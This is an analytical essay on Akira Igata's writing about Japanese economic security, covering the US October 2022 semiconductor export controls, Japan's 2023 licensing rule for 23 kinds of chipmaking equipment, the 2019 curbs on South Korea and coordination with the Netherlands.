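# Akira Igata on semiconductor export controls and Japan's alignment with US restrictions

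## Igata's work and the two sets of export controls

Akira Igata is a researcher at the University of Tokyo who works on economic security, which means protecting a country from economic threats such as cut-off supplies or the loss of sensitive technology. Governments do this partly through export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how leave a country. Two sets of controls shape Japan's position in the US-China contest over chips. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment to China (the October 2022 rule). In 2023, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which issues the country's export licences, began requiring a licence to export 23 categories of chipmaking equipment (the 23-item rule).

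Igata is a project lecturer and heads the Economic Security Intelligence Lab at the University of Tokyo's Research Center for Advanced Science and Technology. He also advises the Japanese government, its bureaucracy and private companies, according to *Akira Igata*, a profile by Pacific Forum, the Honolulu think tank where he is a senior advisor. The profile doesn't name the companies, so it is unclear whether any of them builds chipmaking equipment. Chips are only one of his interests. The university's *IGATA Akira* lists disinformation, human rights diplomacy and cellular agriculture (food grown from cells) among his specialties.

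The role that matters most for weighing Igata's views on China is his non-executive directorship of the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC), though IPAC's *Prof. Akira Igata* gives his title as advisor. The alliance was founded in 2020, brings together lawmakers from around 30 countries and pushes for tougher policies towards Beijing. Chinese state media describe it as made up of "anti-China" forces, and Beijing has sanctioned several of its members, as DW's *Challenging China* (2023) reported. Igata (2022) wrote in *Japan’s burgeoning economic security strategy* that Japan depends on China for over 700 imported goods, a figure he took from a draft IPAC document. He therefore takes part in the debate over China policy as well as studying it, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

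"Japan's New Economic Statecraft", Igata's longest treatment of the subject, predates both rules. He wrote it with the analyst Brad Glosserman, and *The Washington Quarterly* published it in 2021. The European University Institute released an earlier draft in May 2022 under Igata's name alone. That draft still refers to Yoshihide Suga as prime minister, so it was written in 2021 at the latest. Igata and Glosserman also wrote "Japan is indispensable again" for *Foreign Affairs*, dated 15 July 2021. In January 2022 Igata spoke on economic statecraft, the use of economic means to pursue foreign policy goals, at an online seminar of the University of California San Diego. Araki (2022) announced the seminar in *Japan's New Economic Statecraft*.

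The later record is thinner. On 11 May 2023 Igata joined a panel of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. According to the Economic Security Intelligence Lab's *The Implications of Japan’s New Economic Security Law* (2023), he said that many Japanese universities' joint research with Chinese companies was a current problem, given China's policy of merging civilian and military technology. On 1 June he discussed the future of Japan's chips, including the moves of private firms, in a webinar described in the Economic Security Research Program's *Global Chip War* (2023). Both talks took place between METI's announcement of the 23-item rule and its entry into force, but neither notice includes his opinion of the rule.

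A short paper on the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) followed, *Balancing the resilience and innovation of Quad critical technology supply chains*. The Australian National University published it on 23 November 2023, according to the Economic Security Intelligence Lab's notice. Igata discussed the same theme in *Why are critical and emerging technologies at the forefront of geopolitical competition?*, an undated episode of the university's podcast. No essay by Igata on either rule has been found, so readers have to infer his position from these texts and talks and from his comments to the press.

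### Why chipmaking equipment is a chokepoint

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries up to billions of switches, called transistors, and the metal wiring that joins them. Factories build chips in layers on a round disc of silicon called a wafer. For a typical layer, one machine cleans the surface and another deposits a thin film. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, onto a light-sensitive coating called resist. Developing the resist uncovers parts of the film, and etching removes those parts. Annealing, a controlled burst of heat, repairs or alters the material, and inspection tools detect defects. The wafer goes through variations of this cycle dozens of times, and an error in one layer can ruin all the work beneath it.

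Manufacturers name each generation of chips in nanometres (billionths of a metre), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet light, which is very hard to produce. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Identifying choke points in the semiconductor supply chain* describes a machine that fires a laser 50,000 times a second at droplets of molten tin, turning them into plasma at 500,000 degrees Celsius.

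The United States, the Netherlands and Japan together control the critical equipment for making leading-edge chips, Taipei Times (2023) reported. The toolmakers it named were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Igata had already written in his draft that the same three countries held most of the market for the most advanced machines. Japan had 26% of the whole equipment market in 2022, second to the United States, according to Domino Theory.

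Market share is only a rough guide to a country's power over a supply chain. A chokepoint is a step controlled by so few suppliers that they can stop supply, and their power depends on whether a factory can find a substitute for a particular machine. A plant with every tool except a suitable etcher cannot finish a wafer, so a country with a quarter of the market can hold a good deal of power over chip production if it sells machines that nobody else does.

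Militaries take more interest in chips than their purchases would suggest. Kawase (川瀬, 2024) notes in *経済安全保障の時間枠組みとWTO安全保障例外*, a paper on economic security and trade law, that governments account for about 2% of final demand for chips worldwide, and armed forces for only part of that. Kawase argues that chips matter to armed forces because of AI. AI helps commanders make decisions by processing far more data than a person can, and a force with weaker AI would struggle against drones steered by an enemy's AI. Training and running these systems takes vast numbers of calculations, which advanced chips do faster and with less electricity than older ones.

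### The October 2022 rule

In *中国向け半導体製造関連規制強化*, a talk to Japanese trade control specialists, Nakano (中野, 2023) lists five elements of the US rule. They fit into three parts.

The first part requires exporters to get a licence to send China advanced chips used for AI or goods destined for Chinese supercomputers. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to products made outside the United States. According to METI's 2024 White Paper, these products fall under US export control if their makers used American technology or software. A Japanese company with no American parent may therefore need a US licence.

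The second part covers equipment and combines two kinds of control. A list control applies to items named by technical specification, whoever the buyer is. An end-use control applies because of what the buyer will do with an item, even if the item is on no list. For example, an American firm needs a licence to sell an ordinary, unlisted vacuum pump if it knows the pump will go into a Chinese factory's production line for advanced chips. The US refuses licences in principle for most such factories, but it reviews applications case by case for factories in China that belong to companies from friendly countries.

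The third part bars American companies, organisations and individuals from supporting the development or production of certain chips in China without a licence, even when the goods involved are not covered by US export law. Nakano reads this too as, in effect, an end-use control. It matters because chipmaking machines need skilled maintenance for years after delivery, and US firms may not repair restricted machines already in Chinese factories (Fortune, 2024).

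Allen, Yeon and colleagues, in *The Post-October 7 World*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describe China's military AI as the rule's ultimate target and restrictions on chip technology as the means. METI's *安全保障貿易管理を巡る最近の動向* (2024), a briefing on trade controls, describes a broader US aim of holding back China's capability in AI and chipmaking. The two descriptions are compatible because civilian and military AI use the same chips, so a rule that blocks one use will block much of the other. But the broader aim looks more like industrial competition, which Japan's White Paper also suggests when it says that US chip policy has moved from relative to absolute superiority.

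The United States has since relaxed part of the rule. It allowed conditional exports of the H200, an advanced AI chip it had generally restricted, after China tightened its controls on rare earths in 2025, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry*.

### The 23-item rule

METI announced Japan's controls on 31 March 2023, two months after Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join the American restrictions. It took public comments until 29 April and issued the final text on 23 May. The rule took effect on 23 July.

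The step was small legally. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence for sensitive exports, a cabinet order names the classes of goods, and a ministerial ordinance gives the specifications. METI changed only the ordinance. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023) explains that this raised the number of controlled categories of chipmaking equipment from 10 to 33. Technology for designing, making or using the new items also needs a licence.

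About 10 Japanese companies make equipment on the list, which covers six steps of production, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*. Most of the 23 entries that Nakagawa and colleagues set out are for one step, deposition.

| Step | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that strip polymer residue and copper oxide so that copper can go on |
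| Deposition | 11 | Machines that form a ruthenium layer from organic metallic compounds |
| Annealing | 1 | Heating equipment that works in a near-vacuum |
| Lithography | 4 | Pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off masks, for extreme ultraviolet light |
| Etching | 3 | Wet etchers that remove silicon germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon |
| Inspection | 1 | Equipment that tests masks for extreme ultraviolet light |

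The lithography entries show how precise a list control can be. For machines that use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more, the exporter multiplies the wavelength by 0.25 and divides by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The result is roughly half the spacing of the finest lines the machine can print in one exposure. If it is 45 or less, the machine needs a licence. A machine that uses 193-nanometre light therefore needs one if its aperture is about 1.07 or more. A lens that works in air cannot go above 1. Immersion machines, which hold a film of water between lens and wafer, reach about 1.35, which gives a result of 35.7. The entry therefore covers immersion machines but not the older dry ones.

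The licence requirement applies to every destination. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* stresses this in response to press reports that the rule targeted China. The rule's text names no target, but the practical burden depends heavily on the destination because METI offers easier terms for some. Exporters normally apply for a licence for each shipment, whereas a bulk licence covers many. METI made its two more generous kinds of bulk licence available for 42 countries and regions, including South Korea and Taiwan but not China. The economists Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi describe the rule as implicitly focused on exports to China, and the licence terms support that description.

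A Japanese toolmaker needs a licence to sell a listed wet etcher to a factory in either Taiwan or China. For Taiwan, it can use a special general bulk licence, which requires an internal compliance programme but covers later Taiwanese orders without a new application for each machine. If the Taiwanese customer also wants the drawings needed to manufacture the etcher, the toolmaker cannot use this licence for them, because no general licence covers design and manufacturing technology for any destination.

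If the toolmaker has a continuing relationship with the Chinese customer, it can ask for a specific bulk licence, which covers repeat sales to one buyer. Otherwise it must apply for a licence for this shipment alone, and METI decides whether to grant it. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the trade minister, said shipments would continue if buyers did not use the goods for military purposes.

CISTEC, a Japanese centre for information on security trade controls, argued in its comments on the draft rule, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), that that test is hard to apply to an etcher. It pointed out that the machine never goes into a weapon, though the chips it helps to make might, mostly in command, communications and surveillance systems that the toolmaker will never see. Chinese law also limits what a customer may tell a foreign supplier about end uses. CISTEC asked METI to rely on information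 from allied governments rather than make exporters investigate end uses themselves.

CISTEC was more favourable about the form of the rule. It preferred Japan's list to the American end-use approach because an exporter can check a machine against a specification and know whether it needs a licence. But if a Chinese customer orders an unlisted machine, the Japanese toolmaker can generally ship it without a licence from METI. Japan does have a catch-all control for unlisted goods with military uses, but by CISTEC's account, in April 2023 it applied to ordinary chips essentially only when METI notified the exporter. An American competitor would need a licence for the same unlisted machine if the factory makes advanced chips. The two countries' lists of machines are close, but the US rule also covers unlisted goods and services, which probably explains why Taipei Times called the Japanese measures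 similar in scope to the American ones while Fortune called them less restrictive.

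## Economic statecraft and strategic indispensability in Igata's account of Japan

A year before the October 2022 rule, Igata and Glosserman argued in "Japan's New Economic Statecraft" that Japan was rebuilding its institutions partly to bring its economic security policy into line with Washington's. Their argument gave readers some indication that Japan would follow the United States on chips. The open draft contains the full argument.

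### The argument of the 2021 article

Igata starts from a conflict between Japan's security and trade interests, which he argues has kept Tokyo from forming a consistent China policy. Japan relies for its security on the United States, its only treaty ally, and he sees no serious doubt in Tokyo about that choice. But China has been Japan's largest trading partner since 2007, and the two neighbours have a territorial dispute. Security concerns push Tokyo towards a harder line on Beijing, while trade encourages cooperation. He finds the same split inside the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and the ministries.

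Igata's figures on dependence are all about China. One is a count of over 700 imported goods that meet three conditions: China supplies more than half of Japan's imports of the good, Japan is a net importer of it, and China has over 30% of world trade in it. None of these conditions measures how badly Japan needs the good or how fast it could find another seller, so a plastic toy could meet all three. Igata also writes that China became the largest buyer of Japanese exports in 2002, but his footnote cites a table of the countries Japan imports from, so the date probably applies to imports.

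Igata gives no comparable numbers for the United States and treats Japan's dependence on it mainly as a matter of defence. Armstrong (2024), in *Economic Security in Japan*, adds that Japan also relies on the United States for technology. That reliance exposes Japanese companies to the foreign direct product rule.

In Igata's account, Japanese officials changed how they saw technology. They grew alarmed at China's efforts to acquire intellectual property by any means, and at its programme for making civilian science serve the armed forces. The government's most important response was a new economic division in the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister. A preparatory office opened in October 2019 and the division in April 2020. With about 20 people, it became the largest of the secretariat's seven units. The foreign, trade and defence ministries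 created or planned matching posts. Japan's parliament, the Diet, also lowered the stake at which a foreign investor needs approval from 10% of a company's shares to 1%.

Igata credits most of this to politicians rather than bureaucrats. Wijaya and Hayes (2023), in *State Transformation and Social Forces Under the Shadow of Economic Security*, call economic security a "bureaucrat-made strategy" and trace it to new sections in METI and the foreign ministry in 2019. The timing partly supports them, because Igata's main evidence is an LDP proposal of December 2020, when the economic division had already been at work for eight months. But Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government created the division, so politicians may still have led.

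Wijaya and Hayes also criticise the literature on economic security more broadly, including work by Igata and Glosserman. They argue that scholars who describe economic security as a set of state tools miss how the policy changes the state itself and which business interests it serves. Igata doesn't appear to have replied. His draft covers party factions, rivalry between ministries and Mitsubishi Electric's new economic security division, so he hardly treats Japan as a single actor. But he never asks which companies gain from the policy, which is a real gap because the policy decides who may sell machines to China.

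Igata writes openly that the reforms aimed to remove any differences between Tokyo and Washington on matters such as telecommunications infrastructure and illicit technology transfers, and that conversations with American officials shaped the structure of the economic division. In *Japan Is Indispensable Again* (Foreign Affairs, 2021), Igata and Glosserman write that the resemblance to American measures is "by design". This assumes that the United States wants partners. The Atlantic Council has since pointed out that Japan built its tools to work alongside Washington, and that President Trump's tariffs cast doubt on how Washington regards Japan.

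The draft ends with six recommendations. Japan and the United States should:

- set up a ministerial committee on economic security;
- start an annual conference on the subject, modelled on Asia's main defence summit;
- put more money and political effort into the Blue Dot Network, which certifies infrastructure projects;
- work with other democracies to reduce dependence on authoritarian countries;
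- develop the means to deter economic coercion;
- put recovery from Covid first, then foster innovation.

Igata mentions chipmaking equipment once, when discussing deterrence. He proposes that Japan, the United States and like-minded countries identify what China needs from abroad, such as the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and warn Beijing that they will take countermeasures if it misbehaves.

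Igata proposes a deterrent under which China keeps its access to the machines as long as it refrains from coercion. The American rule of October 2022 draws on the same chokepoint, but it restricted the machines immediately, whatever Beijing did about trade. Because a government that has already cut off a supply can no longer threaten to do so, Igata's proposal should not be read as advance support for the rule.

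Igata says little in the draft about export controls more generally. He mentions METI's guidance to universities on exporting nuclear, radar and other technology with military uses. He does not propose a new list of controlled goods, but he wants Tokyo and Washington to agree on which emerging technologies matter so that they can develop them and protect the intellectual property.

### Strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability

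The draft does not use the terms "strategic autonomy" and "strategic indispensability", which came to shape Japanese policy, although Igata cites the document that put them forward, the Liberal Democratic Party of Japan's *Recommendations Toward Developing Japan’s “Economic Security Strategy”* (2020). Strategic autonomy means reducing excessive dependence on other countries for essential goods, so that daily life and the economy can carry on in any circumstances. Strategic indispensability means holding products or technology that other countries cannot do without, and the party wanted Japan to hold that position in more industries.

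For autonomy, the party gave the government the lead in identifying core industries, such as energy, food and finance, and checking whether Japan can stockpile the goods they need, find substitutes or call on enough suppliers. For indispensability, the party acknowledged that it is hard to choose the industries in advance. It left most of the work to private companies, with government support, and suggested starting with materials and components in which Japan already has an overwhelming lead. It also warned that a technology that matters today could become obsolete and no longer be worth protecting.

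Igata's recommendations fit this scheme, although he does not use its vocabulary. Cutting dependence on authoritarian countries is a form of autonomy, and a threat to withhold chipmaking equipment works only if Japan and its partners are indispensable. On export controls, however, the party was more specific than Igata. It asked the government to supplement the existing international regime through closer coordination among like-minded countries, partly to ensure a level playing field for business. This request anticipated the 23-item rule more closely than anything in Igata's article.

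Fumio Kishida pledged to secure both autonomy and indispensability in his 2021 campaign for the party leadership, according to The Japan Times (2021), which warned that politicians might use economic security to justify protectionism. As prime minister he then took the Economic Security Promotion Act through the Diet in May 2022, the year the party had asked for. The Act has four parts:

- resilient supply chains;
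- secure and reliable essential infrastructure;
- support for critical technologies;
- non-disclosure of patents on sensitive technology.

The supply chain and infrastructure parts mainly serve autonomy, and the other two mainly serve indispensability. None of them deals with export licences.

Igata's comments to the news site Euractiv in June 2023 focus on autonomy. ESIL's *【メディア引用】 Euractive(2023/06/14)* (2023), a notice from his lab, reports that he described growing awareness of economic security in Japan and said the EU, then writing its own strategy, could learn from Japan's measures for supply chains and critical infrastructure. Igata posted that he had also discussed why awareness had grown and how the private sector was responding, but the notice doesn't include his reasons. The draft is the closest guide to them. It stresses Chinese acquisition of technology and also the pandemic,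 which persuaded doubters that the government needed to coordinate. The notice doesn't list export controls among the lessons for the EU, though METI had just issued the 23-item rule.

Autonomy and indispensability can conflict. To gain autonomy, the government may use subsidies and rules to move companies from cheaper foreign goods to Japanese ones. In *What Japan needs to do to boost its economic security*, University of Tokyo professor Kazuto Suzuki (2021) warns that this could make some industries less competitive. A company that pays more for its inputs will find it harder to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and so to remain indispensable.

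Sales to China also create a conflict between indispensability and autonomy. If a Japanese toolmaker sells an etcher that nobody else can make, every Chinese factory that installs one adds to Japan's indispensability. But the toolmaker also comes to depend more on Chinese revenue, and autonomy is supposed to reduce that kind of exposure. If METI refuses the export licence, both the exposure and the factory's reliance on Japan shrink. Yongtao Gui of Peking University describes Japan as following the United States while trying to balance preventing technology leaks against continuing to export to China.

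A customer country to which Japan is indispensable lacks autonomy, and it can be expected to try to reduce its dependence on Japan.

### What happened after Japan used its leverage on South Korea

South Korea acted to reduce its dependence on Japanese suppliers after July 2019, when METI tightened licensing for three materials that South Korean chip and display makers bought from Japan: photoresist, used in lithography; hydrogen fluoride, used to etch and clean wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, used in flexible displays. Exports were still allowed, but exporters lost their bulk licences and had to apply for each contract separately. METI cited inappropriate handling of sensitive goods, and the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) described the change as a licensing update to reduce security risks. News media mostly reported it as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that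 ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour. Whatever the motive, Korean buyers learned that Japan could hold up their supplies.

The Japan Times (2019) reported that three Japanese companies then controlled roughly 90% of the market for the photoresist used with extreme ultraviolet light. But suppliers and experts were already warning that the curbs could erode Japan's dominance, according to Taipei Times (2019).

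Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, measured the results up to May 2021 by comparing Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of related products and its exports to other countries. This removes the effects of shocks that hit a whole product or a whole country, such as the pandemic.

Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019 and were still depressed in 2021. South Korea's total imports of the chemical barely changed, because buyers turned to suppliers in the United States and Taiwan. Japan's exports of fluorinated polyimide showed no clear effect.

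Japanese exports of photoresist barely changed, partly because the controls covered only special types such as those for extreme ultraviolet light, which made up less than 1% of the customs category by quantity. METI also brought back bulk licences for some photoresist sales that December. Yet the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold. Makioka and Zhang link this to press reports that Samsung had begun buying photoresist there from a joint venture between JSR, a Japanese company, and the Belgian research centre IMEC. Japan's government lost some control over the supply, since METI doesn't license shipments from Belgium, but a Japanese company kept a share of the business.

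Prices help explain why hydrogen fluoride was easier to replace. In 2018 South Korea paid $1.77 a kilogram for the Japanese product and $1.86 for the Chinese one, and it already bought about twice as much from China. Japanese photoresist cost about $150 a kilogram and Chinese photoresist about $5, so the two were probably not substitutes. These averages cover broad customs categories and can hide differences in purity, but they suggest Japan's leverage over hydrogen fluoride was weak from the start.

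Between 2019 and 2022, Japan's share of South Korea's hydrofluoric acid imports fell from 32.2% to 7.7%, while its share of photoresist imports fell only from 88.3% to 77.4%, according to Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. Japan agreed to lift the curbs in March 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials*, but its photoresist share kept falling. The trade publication SemiMedia (2025) reports that the share fell from 93.2% in 2018 to 65.4% in 2024, and credits a South Korean government programme to develop local production.

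A supplier can therefore keep some leverage after using it if its product is hard to copy, but the customer starts looking for alternatives and keeps looking after the controls end. Companies can regain some of the lost leverage. Jang, in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*, reported that in 2021 JSR bought Inpria, an American company that made photoresist for extreme ultraviolet light and had received investment from Samsung and SK Hynix.

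Surprisingly, Igata's draft doesn't mention the South Korean episode, even though it was Japan's own recent experience with the kind of countermeasure he recommends. The evidence does support one condition he insists on, that deterrence needs a broad group of countries. South Korea could switch to American and Taiwanese suppliers because Japan had acted alone. Makioka and Zhang likewise conclude that unilateral controls may be ineffective. But even a coalition that closes off foreign alternatives can't stop the customer from building its own industry, and China has far more money for that than South Korea.

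Suzuki doubts that indispensability deters much. A crude oil exporter that doesn't depend on Japanese technology has little to fear from losing it, and Japan's ever-wider sanctions on North Korea have failed to stop that country's missile and nuclear programmes. Suzuki was criticising the LDP's proposals rather than Igata's narrower version, which is meant to deter economic coercion, not weapons programmes, and is aimed at China, which does need foreign equipment. The North Korean comparison is weak against that version, but the point about dependence still applies because the threat weakens as China learns to make the equipment itself.

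Suzuki would also use indispensability to gain influence over international trade rules. The model is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Japan rescued after the United States withdrew. This influence works more slowly than a threat, but Japan can use it without giving its customers a reason to leave.

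## Coordination with the United States and the Netherlands

South Korea got around Japan's 2019 export controls by buying from American and Taiwanese companies. The United States faced a similar problem when it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, because China could buy from Japanese and Dutch toolmakers instead. The United States needed Japan and the Netherlands to join the restrictions, and they agreed to in January 2023.

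### The argument for joint controls

Gregory Allen and Emily Benson set out the argument against acting alone in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published soon after the agreement. They estimate that China would probably need decades to replace American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had increasingly stayed out of product lines that American firms dominate, because a rival machine could cost billions of dollars to develop and win few customers. A US ban makes entry more attractive by leaving the Chinese market open to newcomers. A Japanese company that built a new deposition tool for China could later sell it in Taiwan, in competition with the American original. The United States would then have lost sales and strengthened its competitors while barely slowing China.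 Officials call this kind of substitution backfilling.

The next step in the argument is that few companies supply chipmaking equipment. American companies dominate several kinds of deposition, etching and process control equipment. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies sold more than 99% of the world's steppers and scanners, the machines that project a chip's pattern onto the wafer. A small group of governments can therefore cut off supply, but only if all of them take part. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had reached the same conclusion in 2021, when it recommended that the three countries align their licensing of advanced lithography machines.

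The argument also depends on China being unable to build the machines itself. Allen and Benson judged in 2023 that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, was more than fifteen years behind its Dutch and Japanese rivals. The case for joint controls weakens as that gap closes.

Igata makes only part of this argument. His 2021 proposal depends on a few countries acting together, but he never considers a Japanese company taking over an American competitor's orders.

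Suzuki, who advises METI, says in the ChinaTalk interview *Japan's Economic Security Renaissance* that buyers will look for the weakest link in any group of countries and exploit it. His example is DMG Mori, a machine tool maker. He says Japanese authorities stopped its exports to China while German regulators let them through.

Objections to backfilling are about commerce as well as security. American toolmakers didn't want to lose Chinese customers to foreign rivals, and CISTEC objected that these companies had come to see themselves as victims of Japanese and Dutch firms. Benson told the New York Times that the Dutch and Japanese had the same worry about their own competitors. Because the commercial and security motives lead to the same policy, it is hard to tell from the policy how much each counted.

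### The January 2023 agreement

Swanson (2023) reports in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* that the United States had been pressing Japan and the Netherlands to limit their exports well before October 2022. It had to rely on persuasion because its foreign direct product rule then covered certain advanced chips made abroad, but not the machines that make them.

According to Suzuki's *Japan Embraces Its Strategic Indispensability in Alliance with the United States* (2023), an essay in the CSIS collection *The Post-October 7 World*, the White House told Japan about the October rule several weeks ahead, which left too little time to study its effects. Tokyo was shocked at first, then somewhat relieved, because no factory in Japan made chips as advanced as those the rule covered. The relief ended when American companies began to complain about Japanese and Dutch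 toolmakers. On 4 November 2022, a reporter asked Nishimura, the trade minister, whether Washington was forcing its allies to copy its rules. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2022) records his reply that Japan was in close contact with the United States and other countries, and that he declined to give details of diplomatic exchanges.

The three governments reached their agreement on 27 January 2023, after high-level meetings in Washington. They neither announced it nor published a text, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal". Allen and Benson thought the secrecy was meant to make Chinese retaliation less likely. Their sources confirmed that the agreement included limits on exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and a commitment not to backfill.

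Allen and Benson had to infer what else the new agreement covered. They reasoned that it must go beyond extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands had already stopped licensing for China in 2019, and that it most likely extended to immersion machines. Japan's rule later supported this inference.

The three countries had a practical reason to avoid the usual forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members keep a common list of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. Changes to the list require consensus, and Russia, a member, had made clear that it would veto them. The list already controlled lithography machines that could print features of 45 nanometres or less, but its formula for feature size put immersion machines above that limit. Japan's 2023 entry keeps the 45-nanometre limit but uses a formula that puts immersion machines within it. Suzuki says Japan had never before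 restricted goods without a decision by an international regime.

The small group also left countries with a lot at stake out of the talks, including South Korea, whose companies make memory chips in China. Wonho Yeon, who wrote the South Korean essay in the CSIS collection, complains that his country was not kept informed and says this should never happen again.

### How far Japan's rule matches the American one

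Hideki Tomoshige compares the two systems in CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. The table also covers the treatment of unlisted machines.

| Point of comparison | US rule of October 2022 | Japan's 23-item rule |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Names China | Applies to every destination |
| Unlisted equipment | Needs a licence if it is going to an advanced chip factory in China | Generally needs no METI licence |
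| Resale from a third country | Stays under US control | Falls outside Japanese law |
| Citizens working in China | Need a licence to support advanced chip production | Need none if they live outside Japan |

The Japan Times reported that the US announcement mentioned China 20 times. Suzuki says Japan's wording differed because the country designed its export controls to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which makes it legally difficult to single out one country on national security grounds. He expected METI to refuse licences for China in practice instead.

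METI had presented the rule as a supplement to Wassenaar, which aims to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and keep weapons from terrorists. CISTEC found this unconvincing. It thought the real purpose was to deter states that use advanced military power to challenge the international order, and it asked METI to explain the threat to businesses and the public more concretely.

The treatment of unlisted equipment matters most for backfilling. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, has some factories that make 14-nanometre chips and others that make older 28-nanometre ones. The United States presumptively refuses licences for any American equipment going to the 14-nanometre factories, even ordinary machines, but the 28-nanometre factories can still buy ordinary machines. Japanese companies can generally still supply ordinary machines to both.

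Resale creates another gap. If a Japanese toolmaker exports a listed machine to a third country with METI's permission and the buyer later sells it to China, Japanese law doesn't cover the second sale. METI can ask the exporter to promise to report resales, but Tomoshige says it can't enforce the promise. CISTEC cited Hong Kong and South Korean media reports of a surge in enquiries about used Japanese equipment, so this gap may have mattered early on.

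The rules on individuals differ just as sharply. A Japanese engineer living in Shanghai needs no licence from METI to help a factory there make advanced chips, and Tomoshige says the Diet would have to amend the law to change that.

### Why METI denied following Washington

The Japanese government said it was not aligning itself with the American measures and that its rule differed in content. The content does differ, as the comparison shows, but the denial leaves out how the rule came about. Suzuki writes that Japan negotiated with the United States for more than six months after October 2022, while also settling with its own companies which machines to include. METI acknowledged in its call for comments that it had considered other countries' latest export controls, as the lawyers Nakagawa and Zhang noted in April 2023.

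CISTEC blamed the denial on how the United States had acted. By moving first and applying its rules to foreign companies, Washington appeared to be forcing its allies to follow, and Japan and the Netherlands both had to spend energy denying this. METI eventually called the rule a measure that Japan itself considered necessary. This puzzled CISTEC, because in June 2021, more than a year before the October 2022 US rule, a government advisory panel had recommended that Japan avoid unilateral controls and take the lead in building a framework among the few countries that hold a technology and share policy aims.

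China gave METI another reason to keep its distance. Rogowsky (2026), in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*, argues that Tokyo lets the United States take the public lead and prefers to act alongside others to avoid provoking Beijing. Suzuki told ChinaTalk that US pressure was "a good excuse" for the government to accept the limits and that Japan hides behind the United States too much. He doesn't think fear of retaliation explains much, since China uses economic coercion anyway.

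Japanese politicians also wanted to keep some freedom on the details. Akira Amari, a former trade minister, shared the American concern about equipment but questioned whether Japan must match the US rules exactly, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Japan remains in a state of limbo* (2023). Japan is "aligned" in that it has restricted many of the same advanced machines, at roughly the same time and for much the same purpose, but it hasn't adopted American law on unlisted goods, resale or citizens abroad.

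### Igata's Quad paper and Suzuki's view

Igata's paper for the Australian National University came out four months after Japan's rule took effect, but it mentions neither that rule nor the American one. Igata argues that the four Quad countries should remove high-risk countries from their supply chains for critical technologies. He means countries with a record of economic coercion and countries that don't hold values such as democracy and human rights. He wants to exclude the first group so that the Quad countries don't have their supplies cut off, and the second so that they don't indirectly help others misuse technology, for example in surveillance. His concern about misuse also gives him a reason to support export controls.

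Igata recommends that the four countries harmonise their export controls and keep common lists of trusted and untrusted organisations. The lists would also guide visas, investment screening and cyber security. A blacklisted Chinese company would then face similar treatment in Tokyo and Washington. CISTEC had asked for something similar in April 2023, because an exporter can check a customer's name far more easily than how the chips will eventually be used. It added that a company which refuses a Chinese customer because of a foreign blacklist risks trouble under Chinese law, and would be safer if Japan had its own list.

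Igata also wants closer coordination on screening outbound investment. Tomoshige found that Japan had no such security screening for semiconductors. Igata's proposals on blacklists and investment would bring Japan closer to American practice. He doesn't discuss resale or citizens working abroad.

Like METI, Igata avoids naming China, but for a different reason. He writes that leaving countries unnamed signals to those now considered high-risk that they may rejoin the supply chains if they change their behaviour. This fits the conditional threat in his 2021 draft.

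In the paper, Igata also warns against protectionism presented as resilience or de-risking. He opposes bringing all production home because that would hinder innovation. He wants the four countries to agree on principles for where to draw the line, but he proposes none and expects governments to decide case by case. That is a weakness, because a government can almost always find a security reason to protect a domestic company. He applies the warning to supply chains, so it is unclear whether he would call it protectionism if the United States demanded that Japanese toolmakers give up sales to China.

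The Quad is poorly suited to controlling chipmaking equipment because it doesn't include the Netherlands. Igata partly allows for this by saying that other countries could join in his proposals. He lists ten overlapping groups that discuss critical technology and suggests scrapping or merging some, but the list doesn't include the arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. No comment by him on the Dutch controls has been found.

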